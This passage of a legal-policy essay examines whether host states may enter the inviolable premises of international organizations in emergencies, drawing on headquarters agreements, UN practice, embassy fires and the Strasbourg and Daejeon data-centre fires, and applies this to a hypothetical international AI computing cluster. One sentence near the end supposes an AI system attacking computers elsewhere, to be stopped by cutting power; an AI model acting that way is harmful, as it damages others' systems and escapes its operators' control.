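The Vienna agreement has unusually full protections for property, archives and possession. If an AI organization copied them into its own headquarters agreement and added an ordinary emergency-entry clause, the clause would presume consent to entry but change nothing else in the agreement.

Section 20 of the IAEA agreement makes the Agency's property immune from "search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other form of interference". The agreement defines property to include what the Agency holds or administers for its statutory functions as well as what it owns, so leased computers would qualify. Section 19 adds immunity from legal process, such as a court order, which the Agency can waive only expressly. Presumed consent to entry is not an express waiver of either immunity, and even an express waiver does not extend to measures of execution,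 such as seizing property to satisfy a judgment.

The UN has interpreted similar words in its 1946 convention very broadly. According to the UN Secretariat, "search" includes any inspection of UN property or check of what a container holds. The authorities should accept the UN's word about what is in a sack or a car instead of opening it. In 1952 the UN protested against interference when a state refused to clear a UN aircraft for takeoff, although the refusal involved no search or damage. A host that prevented an organization from restarting its computers after a fire would be doing something similar.

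The same principle can protect content. In the *Memorandum to the Chief of Centre Services*, a UN legal opinion, the organization refused to submit its films to a member state's censors, partly because of the convention's rule on property. An organization might raise the same objection if a host insisted on examining its software before letting the software run again.

Taken literally, a ban on "any other form of interference" would stop a firefighter from spraying water on a server. An emergency-entry clause would then be almost useless, so a tribunal would have to read the two provisions together. On a sensible reading, responders may wet, disconnect or move equipment as far as the danger requires, but may not examine it, copy its contents or keep it. If a damaged battery could reignite, they can take it somewhere safe, but the organization should be able to send someone with it and recover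 it once the danger has passed.

Section 21 of the Vienna agreement provides that "The archives of the IAEA shall be inviolable wherever located", so a firefighter who enters in an emergency has no right to photograph an open file. The definition of archives lists items such as records, documents, films and sound recordings. The 1957 text does not mention computer files, but the list is introduced by the word "includes" and "records" is a broad term, so stored data probably count. It is less certain that the weights of a trained AI model are "records". They would still be property under Section 20, but a new agreement should mention them by name.

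Possession has the strongest protection of the three. Section 2(c) requires Austria to ensure that the Agency "shall not be dispossessed of all or any part of the headquarters seat" without its "express consent". The word "express" excludes presumed consent, so a host could not rely on an emergency-entry clause to take over even one room.

The agreement does not define dispossession. A cordon around a burnt hall for one night would hardly qualify, but changing the locks and excluding the staff for a month clearly would. Disputes are more likely over cases in between, such as when officials keep a building closed for ten days because they think the roof may fall. Even if the emergency lasts as long as the danger, as the host would argue, the need for prompt action does not. If the agreement has a contact condition, the presumption of consent should lapse once the officials can reach the organization's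 head, usually within hours. If it has none, the duty to consult still applies, and the longer the officials stay without agreement, the more their presence looks like dispossession.

The 2025 advisory opinion makes it harder to argue that an emergency suspends these protections. The International Court of Justice (2025) held by ten votes to one that Israel must fully respect the inviolability of UN premises and the immunity of UN property from any form of interference. It described these protections as essential to the UN's work "under all circumstances", including armed conflict. If armed conflict does not suspend property immunity, it is hard to see how a fire in a machine room could. Lawyers still disagree about the effect of war. Völkerrechtsblog's *The UN in the Line of Fire* describes one view that the law of armed conflict prevails over the UN's immunities during military operations,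 and another that the immunities are absolute.

### Agreements that are silent

Legal writers disagree about whether officials may enter in an emergency when the agreement, like those for New York and Vienna, does not presume consent. Dikker Hupkes summarises the main positions.

Brandon (1951), writing about the New York agreement, took the broadest view and found implied consent to entry in cases of force majeure or an act of God, and also when the authorities believed in good faith that someone was about to commit a crime on the premises. Muller (1995) thought the written clauses, for practical purposes, expressed a general rule for emergencies. Duffar (1982) suggested a narrower exception for organizations that carry out dangerous activities or have no adequate security service, but acknowledged that this was controversial. Dikker Hupkes requires an express clause for emergency entry.

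Brandon's position is hard to reconcile with what the UN and the United States had done two years earlier. If the New York agreement already implied a right to enter in a disaster or to prevent a crime, the United States had little reason to ask for one in 1949, though states do sometimes write down rights they already have, to avoid arguments later. The UN granted the request only until it had made its own security arrangements, and excluded the Manhattan building it already occupied. It would hardly have set these limits if it had thought that the same rights existed everywhere on the site.

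Later practice in New York was also strict. The UN Secretariat reports that the UN generally refused to let local officials inspect its fire alarms, lifts and escalators, particularly if they claimed a right to come at any time. UN staff inspected the equipment themselves and worked with the local authorities to make sure it met the safety standards, as they did for new smoke detectors in 1963. The UN made very few exceptions, for equipment it could not check itself, such as a window-washing machine, and even then it required advance notice. This practice confirms that the UN did not regard the fire-regulation proviso as a right of entry. However, it concerned routine inspections, so it does not prove that the UN would have kept out firefighters during a fire.

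Force majeure is also a poor basis for entry. In the modern law of state responsibility, it covers events that make it materially impossible for a state to perform an obligation. Officials can still stay outside during a fire, even though doing so is a terrible choice.

Muller's argument from the number of written clauses could support either side. Drafters may repeat the rule because everyone accepts it, or because it would not apply otherwise. The debates on embassies and permanent missions favour the second explanation, since delegates and experts argued over whether to include the exception at all. In 1969 the Council of Europe's legal committee recommended that agreements contain a clause like the consular one, but thought it might be unnecessary in some circumstances, for instance where an organization had its own emergency services. The committee therefore treated the clause as something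 the parties choose to include.

Most writers on embassies take a similar view. *The Abuse of Diplomatic Privileges and Countermeasures* (1986), an article on the 1961 convention, notes that the convention defined inviolability in absolute terms even though exceptions to protect human life had always been controversial. The Inter-American Juridical Committee, a legal advisory body of the Organization of American States, holds that the rule for embassies permits no exception. Redder considers a fire in an embassy whose head does not or cannot consent to entry, and finds that interpreting the rule on inviolability offers no solution. A tribunal might be more willing to find an exception for international organizations, but the embassy rule weakens any claim that inviolability everywhere has an unwritten exception for fires.

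Duffar's suggestion is the most relevant to an AI cluster, which would contain a lot of electrical equipment and might do work that the host considered dangerous. The suggestion has some appeal because a hazardous site puts its neighbours at more risk than an office does. But it would let a host expand its own rights by classifying an organization's work as dangerous, and the Vienna agreement shows that parties can agree on safeguards for such facilities instead. By Duffar's own reasoning, a well-trained fire team on site would also weaken the case for implied consent.

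The view that an express clause is required is therefore stronger in law. The result is harsh when people are trapped inside and nobody answers the phone, because without such a clause the host has no right to enter. Few organizations would complain about a rescue in that situation, and the host would have a separate defence if one did.

### The plea of necessity

The plea of necessity belongs to the law of state responsibility, which governs what follows when a state breaks an international obligation. It excuses the host for a breach it would otherwise have to answer for, but it neither permits officials to enter nor changes the meaning of the agreement. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes it as a defence for a state that can protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril only by breaching an obligation owed to a less imperilled state.

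The standard formulation of the necessity plea is Article 25 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The breach must be "the only way" to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot use the plea if the obligation itself excludes it, or if the state contributed to the situation.

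A fire crew that breaks into a burning building to save people, after failing to reach anyone with authority, would have a good case. The lives are an essential interest, the danger is immediate, and a brief entry does the organization little harm. The case would be weak if the organization's own firefighters were already fighting the fire, because entry would not be the only way to protect people.

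The rule on contribution could matter at a computing site. If the host cut off the electricity and the machines caught fire because their cooling failed, the host would have helped create the emergency and probably could not plead necessity. An ordinary emergency-entry clause has no such rule, so the organization would have to argue that a host acts in bad faith when it relies on an emergency of its own making.

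Article 25 also fits organizations awkwardly. It requires weighing the host's interest against those of states and the international community, but does not mention an organization to which the host owes the obligation. A host might therefore claim that the organization's interests don't count. That would be odd, since the member states created the organization to pursue their own interests, which a tribunal could easily take into account.

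A host that is refused entry might also plead necessity. If the agreement has an emergency-entry clause with a contact condition, the organization could reply that the agreement excludes this plea, because the parties had already decided how to handle emergencies and had left the final decision to the head of the organization. This argument is persuasive for ordinary fires, which the drafters clearly had in mind. It is less persuasive for a catastrophe that threatens thousands of people outside the premises, because nothing in such a clause suggests that the host agreed to accept that danger.

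Necessity excuses a breach only while the peril lasts. Once the fire is out, the obligation to stay off the premises applies in full again, and the host may still have to pay for the damage. The plea could therefore excuse forcing a door or cutting a cable, but it would be very hard to use it to justify keeping a building or removing computers that no longer endangered anyone.

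## What happened in actual fires and other emergencies

The public record contains no case of a host state seizing an international organization's premises under an emergency-entry clause, but it covers only a few fires and other emergencies at these organizations. In the best-documented one, the discovery of a suspected chemical warfare agent in New York in 2007, UN staff themselves called in the host authorities. There are a few more cases involving embassies and consulates, including an allegation that intelligence officers posing as firefighters entered a burning embassy.

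### Forced entries before 1967

The UN Secretariat reported in its 1967 study of practice that hosts had generally respected the rule on entry. It also described five breaches between 1949 and 1957 without naming the governments, and warned that the list was incomplete.

In 1949 officials entered a UN information centre and asked an employee to come out for questioning. The employee refused and stayed in the building until the matter was clear, and the foreign ministry apologised after the Secretary-General protested. In 1952 soldiers entered the premises of a UN armistice commission. In 1954 an army officer entered a building that two UN bodies shared and sealed a UN radio station there. Military police forcibly removed a UN official from the same building in 1956, and three detectives came back about ten minutes later and ordered a second official to follow them. In January 1957 a security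 officer tried to detain an official from that building.

None of these descriptions mentions a fire, an accident or any other emergency. That is only weak evidence that hosts don't use emergencies as pretexts. The UN's 1946 convention on privileges, which covers most of its offices, has no emergency-entry clause that an official could cite as an excuse. The governments also seem to have been willing to enter without an excuse.

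The sealing of the radio station most resembles what a host might do at a computing site. The officer presumably put important equipment out of use and did not have to take over the building or remove anything. The Secretariat's account does not give the officer's reason or the date the station reopened.

A companion study on the specialized agencies and the IAEA, held in the World Bank's archives, describes breaches as extremely rare and gives two examples. At a regional office of the World Health Organization, national authorities violated the premises during a dispute over labour claims by locally recruited staff. Talks with the government were continuing when the Secretariat wrote the study. At UNESCO's headquarters in Paris, an employee of the staff service led the police into the basement to arrest a junior member of staff.

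UNESCO protested, and the French government ordered the police unit responsible not to do it again. UNESCO then warned everyone who worked in the building, including employees of a bank and a travel agency with offices there, that they would face disciplinary measures if they helped cause another violation. This was not an emergency, but the same thing could easily happen in one, because the person who opens the door to a fire crew at night is likely to be a guard, a cleaner or a tenant's employee, and few of them will know whose consent the agreement requires.

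### The UNESCO fire of 1984

One Wednesday night in 1984, a fire spread through five floors of the south wing of UNESCO's headquarters and destroyed about 27,000 square feet of offices, along with some classified files. The police said the next day that arsonists had set the fire and meant to destroy the entire building, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UNESCO fire destroys documents*. Time's *United Nations* describes a series of suspicious fires at the headquarters that week.

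The timing attracted attention because the United States had announced in December that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 1984, complaining of waste and mismanagement. The General Accounting Office, which audits US government spending, was about to examine UNESCO documents for a congressional investigation. UNESCO officials stressed that not all the archives were in the burnt area, and there was no sign that the lost files were the ones the auditors wanted.

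The Christian Science Monitor did not report who let the fire service or the police into the building or when they left, and it mentioned no protest from UNESCO. The investigators reached a view about the cause within a day, so they had probably examined the damage by then. UNESCO, as the victim of a crime, had good reason to let them.

The fire shows why the line between relief and investigation matters. Once a fire looks like arson, the police have a good reason to stay after the flames are out, in rooms where confidential papers may be lying on the floor. An organization that trusts the host will usually agree to this. The choice is much harder if it suspects that the host or one of its allies started the fire, because keeping the police out may also mean losing its best chance of finding out who did it.

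The UNESCO fire also shows that closed premises can fail to protect what is inside them. No French court or inspector could reach the files that burned, but UNESCO lost them anyway. An organization that keeps copies of its files elsewhere has less to fear from a fire and from anyone who comes in to fight it.

### Chemical samples in a New York office

The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had inspected Iraq's weapons programmes, was closing in the summer of 2007 after the Security Council ended its mandate. On 24 August, staff sorting its files in Manhattan found two small plastic packages that held metal and glass containers of liquid. The packages carried only an inventory number. According to Fox News, officials had to search the commission's large archives and did not identify the material until Wednesday, 29 August. The inventory listed it as phosgene,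 a choking agent used in the First World War.

The inspectors called the FBI, according to The Washington Times (2007), which reported that the box had probably arrived from Baghdad around 1996 and that nobody had opened it since. Hazardous-materials experts from the FBI and the New York police removed the samples in three steel containers, which were then flown out of the city. CBS News' *Chemical Agents Found Near U.N. HQ* quotes a UN spokeswoman as saying that there was no immediate danger and that the UN had not evacuated the office. The American authorities tested the samples and found nothing harmful. The UN thanked the host for resolving the matter, according to UN News' *Suspicious material found in UN office not harmful, US authorities conclude* (2007).

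The office was about a block north of the main headquarters, but the UN has long held that the same rule on entry applies to such offices. In 1965 it told a member state that rented offices were as inviolable as UN-owned buildings, and its lawyers later took the same view of leased space in New York. The FBI therefore needed consent, which the UN gave by asking for help. The UN also let the Americans take the samples away and test them, which presumed consent to entry would not have covered.

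The UN controlled the timing as well as the entry. Its staff had the packages for five days before they knew what might be inside, and for about a decade before that, nobody in the office seems to have known the packages were there. An emergency-entry clause would not have helped the host during that time, because its officials did not know of the danger. For a site with hazardous equipment, a duty to notify the host promptly of certain incidents might protect the neighbours better than a broad right to enter, and it would intrude less on the organization's independence.

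An ordinary clause probably would not have applied, even after the UN identified the samples. The containers had survived for years, the UN saw no immediate risk, and the tests found nothing dangerous. Under a strict trigger, such as the one in the Iran–US Claims Tribunal's agreement, the host would have had trouble showing that there was a disaster. It would have had a better case under a clause that covered imminent danger, because an inventory entry for phosgene is a reasonable ground for concern, but it would still have had to explain why it could not wait for an answer from the UN. Because the UN invited the authorities in, the host did not have to make either case.

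The case is fairly good evidence that an organization will call in the host when it lacks skills it needs. UNMOVIC had spent years handling weapons information that governments regarded as extremely sensitive, yet it asked the FBI, an investigative agency, to come into its office. None of the news reports suggests that the team searched for anything else, but they are short and based largely on official statements, so a discreet look at the files is unlikely to have appeared in them.

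### Police who were already inside

The UN uses its own security staff to keep order at its New York headquarters. According to the UN Secretariat, by 1967 the UN had invited the city's police into the building only rarely, after acts of violence or other wrongdoing. It also admitted American police when heads of state and other prominent guests visited, to avoid a gap between American and UN protection. The police were not supposed to carry out police duties inside, and the UN remained responsible for security.

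This type of arrangement mattered in 2002, when an Illinois postal worker climbed the fence at UN headquarters with a handgun and fired into the air to protest human rights violations in North Korea. Secret Service agents tackled him. They were there to guard a visiting dignitary, according to The Washington Times (2003), so nobody had to decide at that moment whether American officials could enter. Tackling him was also close enough to their guard duties that the UN had little reason to object.

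The incident provides little evidence of how the host would have behaved if its agents had been outside. It shows that a host may already have people on the premises when an emergency begins. At an AI cluster, they might be export-control inspectors, military guards or staff from a national laboratory that shares the site. An emergency-entry clause governs entry, and these people would already be inside. The agreement, or the terms on which the organization admits them, should therefore specify what they may do if an alarm goes off.

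American authorities have also shown that they can enforce the law without entering the premises. In 1961 they arrested a UN employee outside the headquarters for a theft inside it. The UN told the judge that it did not object to a trial under local law, and the court found the employee guilty. The defendant argued that the UN should have consented before the indictment, but the court held that the section on entry did not apply because the arrest took place outside. Dikker Hupkes recommends the same approach for the vandal behind the fence, and it worked in this case because the authorities could wait.

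After a smaller accident, the immunity of the people involved can be a bigger obstacle to investigators than getting onto the premises. In 1959 someone proposed letting Swiss officials enter the UN's grounds in Geneva after a traffic accident to carry out the usual inquiry. Admitting them raised little difficulty, but the drivers and passengers might be UN officials with or without diplomatic immunity, employees of other agencies or government delegates, and each group had its own procedure for waiving immunity. The UN could not find a simple procedure that covered them all. After an accident at a jointly owned computing site, investigators might similarly get into the building quite easily and then find that few of the witnesses had to answer their questions.

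### Fire safety at the UN in New York

In 1985, the chief of the UN's security service asked about fire prevention in four leased buildings near the headquarters. A UN legal memorandum of 28 May advised that the UN had to follow the city's fire rules there. The leases required it, since the landlords had to obey those rules and passed the duty on to their tenants. The UN had also made no regulation of its own on the subject and seemed unlikely to make one.

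In its main buildings, too, the UN agreed to follow the city's fire regulations because it regarded them as objective and reasonable. The lawyers added that compliance would make it easier for the local authorities to act in a fire or other disaster. They recommended direct talks with the city's fire authorities to agree on prevention standards and on what to do once a fire had started.

The lawyers evidently expected the city to fight a fire in the UN's offices. They did not suggest that the city could presume the UN's consent, and they wanted the two sides to settle the matter beforehand, as Dikker Hupkes later advised.

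Leased space also complicates where a fire crew needs consent. A supplemental agreement of 1966 added parts of two buildings to the UN's headquarters district. In one building, it covered the offices, rooms, halls and corridors on the third floor, but not the stairways and lifts that gave the public access to other floors. A crew could therefore reach the UN's part of the third floor without consent, but would need consent to enter it. In the other building, the agreement excluded the space rented by a savings bank and a delicatessen until the UN took it over for offices. The city could have fought a fire in the delicatessen without the UN's consent, but would have needed consent to enter the UN's rooms if the fire spread there.

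A lease may also give the landlord access. In 1967 the IAEA was renting its laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, from a semi-public Austrian body for atomic research. Such a landlord might well have its own safety officers and reasons to enter. An organization that rents part of a computing site should check that the lease does not give the landlord, or officials acting through the landlord, access that the headquarters agreement does not allow.

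The UN had promised to follow the fire regulations, but in November 2003 The Washington Times reported that its main tower, the Secretariat building, did not meet local building codes, lacked sprinklers and contained a great deal of asbestos. City inspectors had never visited it. A dispute about smoking had prompted the article. Diplomats were still smoking in the delegates' lounges after the city had banned smoking in public places, although a UN legal adviser had told the General Assembly's legal committee that the ban fully applied there. A city official called the local laws "applicable, but unenforceable".

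This is the clearest recorded example of a host holding back over fire safety. The city evidently knew that a tall building full of people had no sprinklers, but it did not send inspectors in against the UN's wishes. The only source is a newspaper article mainly about something else, and the claim that inspectors had never visited may be too strong, since the UN had allowed a few equipment tests.

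The example also shows the weakness of relying on an organization to apply the host's fire code voluntarily. The UN accepted the city's standards in principle, but in 2003 it still lacked a basic protection, and outsiders could compel it to act only through arbitration. A host could therefore fairly ask for regular inspections at a new site. The founders of an AI organization might reasonably agree, perhaps with inspectors whom both sides choose. If they refuse, the host may ask for a broader emergency-entry clause instead.

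### Fires at embassies and consulates

Fire broke out at the Israeli embassy in Paris at about 2:20 one morning in May 2002 and badly damaged four levels of the building. About 150 firefighters fought it for two hours, five of them were slightly injured, and some 60 people had to leave the building next door, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israeli Embassy Blaze in Paris Investigated*. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, firefighters needed the ambassador's consent to enter, even during a fire.

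With that much damage on four levels, some of the firefighters very probably went inside. The news reports do not record who agreed to this, and quite possibly nobody raised the question. According to Dawn, the Israeli ambassador, Elie Barnavi, told a radio station that the police were at the scene but had "not yet been able to enter the building". The remark could mean that the police were waiting for permission, or only that the ruins were too hot.

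The police laboratory began its investigation less than an hour after the fire was out and found no evidence of foul play, Dawn reported a week later. Israel seems to have welcomed the investigation, since the ambassador spoke openly about it beforehand. The two governments were friendly and both wanted to rule out terrorism, so they had little to argue about, and the case does not show what would have happened if the embassy had refused.

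In the best-known alleged case of a pretext, American officials said that Soviet intelligence officers had entered the US embassy in Moscow as firefighters during fires in 1977 and 1991. This remains an allegation by one rival against another, and it would be hard to prove because people in helmets and breathing masks look much alike. The officials alleged spying during the fires, not an attempt to keep the building.

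If the allegation is true, it shows a risk that the wording of a clause can't remove, because an embassy that has asked for help, or can't refuse it, has to admit whoever arrives in uniform. An AI organization would face the same risk even under an agreement with a strict contact condition or no emergency-entry clause. It could reduce the risk by agreeing with the host on a list of named responders and by sending an escort with each crew, though the escort may not be able to follow the crew in a fast fire.

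Fire crews have also stayed outside when relations were hostile. They reportedly did so at the Russian consulate in San Francisco in 2017 and at the Chinese consulate in Houston in 2020. The United States had ordered both consulates to close, and staff were apparently burning papers. The consular convention's presumption of consent gave American officials who wanted to see inside at least some legal argument for entering.

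The fires at the two consulates would have been a poor basis for assuming consent to entry. People burning their own papers under control are not facing a disaster, and it is difficult to assume they consent if they turn the fire crew away. Still, the host had the most obvious motive to stretch the rule in these cases. The reported restraint suggests that local fire officers do not treat every sight of smoke as permission to enter. It is weaker evidence of what a national government would do if it badly wanted something inside, because both consulates were about to close anyway and the United States could wait.

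### What the records leave out

The UN Secretariat's surveys depend on what organizations chose to report. Most of the findings in the companion study, for instance, are each agency's account of its own experience. The Secretariat published a supplement, *Relations between States and international organizations*, in 1985, but both surveys date from long before anyone proposed an internationally owned AI cluster.

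Some entries leave no public record because they are harmless. If a fire crew puts out a small kitchen fire and leaves, neither side has a reason to write to a foreign ministry about it. Emergency-entry clauses may therefore have worked many times without producing a case that lawyers could cite. The record also does not show how often heads of organizations have refused entry in a real emergency, since a refusal that did no harm would be just as easy to forget.

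Other entries may have gone unreported because they were embarrassing. An organization that catches officials photographing its files during a fire still depends on their government for visas, electricity and police protection, so it may prefer a private apology to a public dispute. The UN Secretariat left out the names of the governments that had forced their way into UN premises, even when it had formally protested.

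Newspapers tend to cover large fires in some detail but concentrate on the damage and the cause. None of the accounts of the UNESCO fire, the Paris embassy fire or the chemical samples records what time the last official left. This may be the most important fact for anyone worried that a host will use an emergency as a pretext, because such a host is more likely to stay too long than to enter without a reason.

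No seizure of an organization's building under an emergency-entry clause has been recorded. This is fairly strong evidence that none has happened, because a host could hardly hide a seizure from the staff it locked out or from the member states. The lack of recorded searches, copying or tampering during emergencies is much weaker evidence that none occurred, since a careful intruder would leave little to report. For an AI cluster, these covert abuses may be more serious than a seizure, because someone who copied a model's weights would not need to keep the building.

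## Data-centre fires and what responders can reach

Two large data-centre fires, in Strasbourg in 2021 and in Daejeon, South Korea, in 2025, have much fuller public timelines than any fire at an international organization. Firefighters needed the electricity off, access to the burning rooms and plenty of water, but they did not need to read what was on the servers. A French company ran the first site and the South Korean government ran the second, so neither had inviolable premises. The two fires show what responders do when no treaty restricts them, so a host that wanted to do much more at an AI cluster would have to explain why.

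### Strasbourg, 2021

At 00:35 on 10 March 2021 an alarm went off at a data centre belonging to the cloud company OVH. *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), by BEA-RI, the French bureau that investigates industrial accidents, reconstructs the night almost minute by minute. Two minutes after the alarm, a guard found thick black smoke in a power room. The first firefighters arrived at 00:59 and saw electric arcs there, so they laid out a hose and waited for someone to turn the electricity off.

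Data centres are hard to switch off because engineers design them to keep running when the mains fail. Someone has to disconnect the grid and disable the generators, which otherwise start by themselves, and then the batteries have to run down. OVH's Strasbourg site had no main switch that anyone could easily reach in a fire. Staff cut the backup power to the burning building at 01:13 and to three others at 01:28. The local grid operator would not work on OVH's own substation at the site, and by the time its crew arrived the fire was too close. The operator cut the supply remotely, from a substation further up the line, at 01:50.

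The batteries probably supplied current for about another twenty minutes. BEA-RI estimates that the site was electrically safe from about 02:30, although it says in its account of the firefighting that all current ended at 03:28. The whole building was already burning by then. The public water supply was also too weak, and crews got enough water only after a fireboat arrived at 02:57. In its reply to the investigators, OVH (2022) objected that the firefighters had two hydrants nearby, not one, but said it did not know whether they had used the second.

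The fire was out at 10:02, and the crews finished work at 18:13, about 17 hours after they arrived. The fire destroyed one building and four of the twelve rooms in another, but nobody was hurt. At the worst point, about 3.6 million websites were offline.

BEA-RI could not determine the cause. Fires broke out almost simultaneously in a set of lead-acid batteries and, in a different room, in the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) connected to them. A UPS keeps servers running on battery power until the generators take over. Technicians had recently serviced the UPS, and a sensor had recorded unusual humidity, but neither was enough to explain the failure.

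OVH evidently stayed in charge of the site after the fire. It commissioned pollution checks and prepared for demolition and a restart, while the prefect, the state's local representative, ordered further environmental tests. When two BEA-RI investigators visited on 11 March, they could enter the building next door, but the burnt one was too unstable.

BEA-RI's investigators had no legal power to take equipment away for testing until French law changed in August 2021, and experts appointed by a Strasbourg court did the forensic work. BEA-RI relied on interviews and on records such as security video, the fire-alarm log, and temperature and humidity readings. It also asked for the failed UPS's operating data, which OVH said it did not have. The records came from the systems that ran the building, so the investigators could study the fire without looking at customers' data.

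### Daejeon, 2025

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a fire broke out as workers were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a fifth-floor server room at the National Information Resources Service, which runs data centres for the South Korean government. The Service wanted the batteries in the basement because it knew that keeping them beside servers was a fire risk. State auditors later found that the workers had not fully cut the power to the battery racks or properly insulated the cable ends. The auditors presumed that sparks between two racks had started the fire, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026).

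South Korea's national AI strategy committee, in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), puts the start of the fire at about 20:15. Power to the server room went off at 23:02, and every system in the centre was shut down between 02:50 and 06:20 the next morning. The main blaze was under control by about 06:30, but the fire was not completely out until 18:00, nearly 22 hours after it started.

The committee does not identify who ordered the power cut. The auditors found that the Service had neglected its own fire manual by not cutting the power before the firefighters arrived. It had then asked them not to use water because it feared for the computer network. The room's gas suppression system went off but had no effect on the batteries, according to Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored*. Officials quoted by the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2025) said that extreme heat had kept crews from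 tackling the fire aggressively.

The fire burned out only one server room, but all 709 systems in the centre stopped, though most were undamaged. Asia News Network's *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze* reports that officials had shut down 551 systems as a precaution against heat damage. A host that asks an organization to switch off a whole cluster because of a fire in one room may therefore be acting in good faith.

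Responders had removed all 384 burnt batteries from the site by 21:36 on the day the fire went out. They kept batteries in a tank of water for two to three days to stop them reigniting, according to Asia Business Daily. Six batteries from where the fire probably started went to the National Forensic Service, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. On 2 October police raided NIRS headquarters in an investigation into professional negligence (Lee 2025, *Police raid NIRS offices over South Korea data centre fire*). At an organization with property immunity, police would have needed the organization's consent to search the offices, and probably to keep the batteries for testing.

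The police investigation of one room evidently didn't require the authorities to keep the operator out of the rest of the building. Police had examined the scene three times by 29 September, not counting the day of the fire, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Form Dedicated Investigation Team for National Information Resources Service Fire*. Network equipment was running again by 11:25 on 28 September, about 17 hours after the fire was out, and work on restoring the computer systems began that evening.

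### Secrecy at the Daejeon centre

Five months before the fire, the National Fire Agency wanted to inspect the Daejeon centre. An official there refused because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *National Information Resources Daejeon Center Unable to Conduct Fire Safety Inspection* reports that inspectors never saw the second to fifth floors, although they checked every floor at the Service's three other centres.

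An inspection could have helped the crews who fought the fire, though it might not have prevented it, because the Service already knew that the batteries were dangerous and the fire started while workers were moving them. A member of parliament, Kim Seonghoe, said the crews took 54 minutes to learn that batteries and servers were in the same room. The fire service's file on the building did not mention lithium batteries, partly because such files did not have to include them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Acting Fire Agency Chief* (2025). Crews also had trouble getting the building plans.

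If one part of a government can keep another out of its server rooms for security reasons, an international organization with valuable AI models will be at least as tempted to keep outsiders out, and inviolability will make that easier. The UN generally kept local inspectors away from its equipment in New York. This is riskier at a computing site, where a crew unfamiliar with the building will take longer to find the danger and may have to search more rooms. An organization therefore has good reason to show firefighters the layout beforehand if it wants them to see as little as possible in an emergency.

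### The hazards of an AI cluster

Fires and power failures at data centres have doubled since 2024, according to DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*. The building boom presumably explains some of that increase. In a survey covered by FireRescue1's *Report examines how fire chiefs are preparing for data center emergencies* (2026), 68 percent of fire chiefs expected data centres to change their departments' planning.

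Lithium-ion batteries, which are replacing lead-acid ones in many data centres, are probably the most serious fire hazard. A damaged cell can go into thermal runaway, producing heat faster than it can lose it. It gives off toxic and flammable gas and heats the cells around it until they fail too. BEA-RI notes that suppression gas is useful against fires outside the batteries because it does less damage to electrical equipment. A lithium battery in thermal runaway needs large amounts of water, which cools the cells as well as putting out the flames. Batteries can also reignite hours or days later, so a crew may need to stay or come back after the visible fire is out.

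AI chips produce a lot of heat in a small space. A single rack can draw more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as an ordinary server rack. If the cooling stops, the chips can overheat within minutes, but they normally slow down and then switch themselves off. Engineers can also shut them down remotely. A cooling failure is therefore an emergency for the operator, but a fire crew seldom has anything to do unless something starts to burn.

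Most large clusters cool their chips with liquid, usually water mixed with additives such as glycol. A leak can cause a short circuit, so staff may have to turn off several racks quickly, but this is ordinarily a repair job. Some sites instead immerse their equipment in special fluids, a few of which can burn. Fire crews need to know before they arrive which fluid is in the building.

Suppression gas can endanger people because some systems lower the oxygen in a room, and carbon dioxide can kill at the concentrations that put out a fire. After a discharge, nobody should enter without breathing apparatus until the room has been ventilated. The organization's engineers may therefore have to wait outside while the host's firefighters work alone among the machines. This would be proper, but it would also be the easiest time for someone posing as a firefighter to misuse that access.

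### What responders need to do

Firefighters at a data centre first need the power off, because they can't safely spray water on live equipment. They may also have to force doors, soak machines that are still working and carry out batteries. They need plans of the building and someone who understands its electrical system. At Strasbourg, OVH's on-call engineers gave the crews technical help throughout the fire, and BEA-RI regarded their presence as one of the factors that limited the damage.

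How much of a site's electricity a fire crew has to cut depends partly on how the operator designed the site. After the fire, OVH began to install remote switches for separate zones, so that an emergency in one zone need not shut down the others. It also rewrote its instructions for cutting the power and invited fire services to visit all its sites. At a cluster with such switches, an official who insisted on turning everything off because of a fire in one battery room would have to give a reason, such as a cooling failure elsewhere.

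Using water is more likely to cause disagreement. The machines in an AI hall may be worth billions of dollars, so its managers will be tempted to ask for gas or for more time, as the managers did at Daejeon. If the premises are inviolable, the head of the organization might allow entry only if nobody sprays the servers, which would be dangerous in a lithium fire. Sprinklers, which the Strasbourg data centre lacked, avoid part of the problem because they can start before the power is off without risking a firefighter's electrocution.

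Firefighters don't need to log in to the computers. An orderly shutdown, which took three and a half hours at Daejeon, does require logins, but the operator's staff can do it. If there is no time, the crew can cut the power, though some work will be lost. Even if the emergency were an AI system attacking computers elsewhere, cutting the power or the network connection would stop the attack from that site. Logging in might help investigators understand what had happened, but that is separate from the emergency response.

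Copying storage does not help control a fire either. Removing AI chips rarely helps, because a chip without power does not reignite as a battery can. A crew might, however, drag a smouldering rack out of a hall, and if the fire started in a server, investigators could reasonably want to examine that server, although whether an emergency-entry clause would cover the investigation is a separate legal question. Investigators would need the power supply and cables, and hardly ever the storage drives. A demand for hundreds of undamaged chips, or for the drives from a hall that did not burn, would go beyond anything investigators are known to have taken after either fire.

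Investigators have a better claim to the building's records. Temperature and alarm logs helped BEA-RI work out how the Strasbourg fire had spread, and an organization that refused to share such logs would look obstructive. At an AI cluster, the logs might also show when and how heavily the machines were used, which the organization could regard as sensitive, but they would not contain its models.

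How long a genuine emergency lasts is harder to judge. Firefighters were at the Strasbourg site for most of a day, and the fire at Daejeon also lasted most of a day. A badly burnt building can stay closed for much longer because it may collapse, as one of the Strasbourg buildings was at risk of doing. Neither fire helps justify a host still keeping engineers out of undamaged halls a week later.

### Stopping, seizing and operating a cluster

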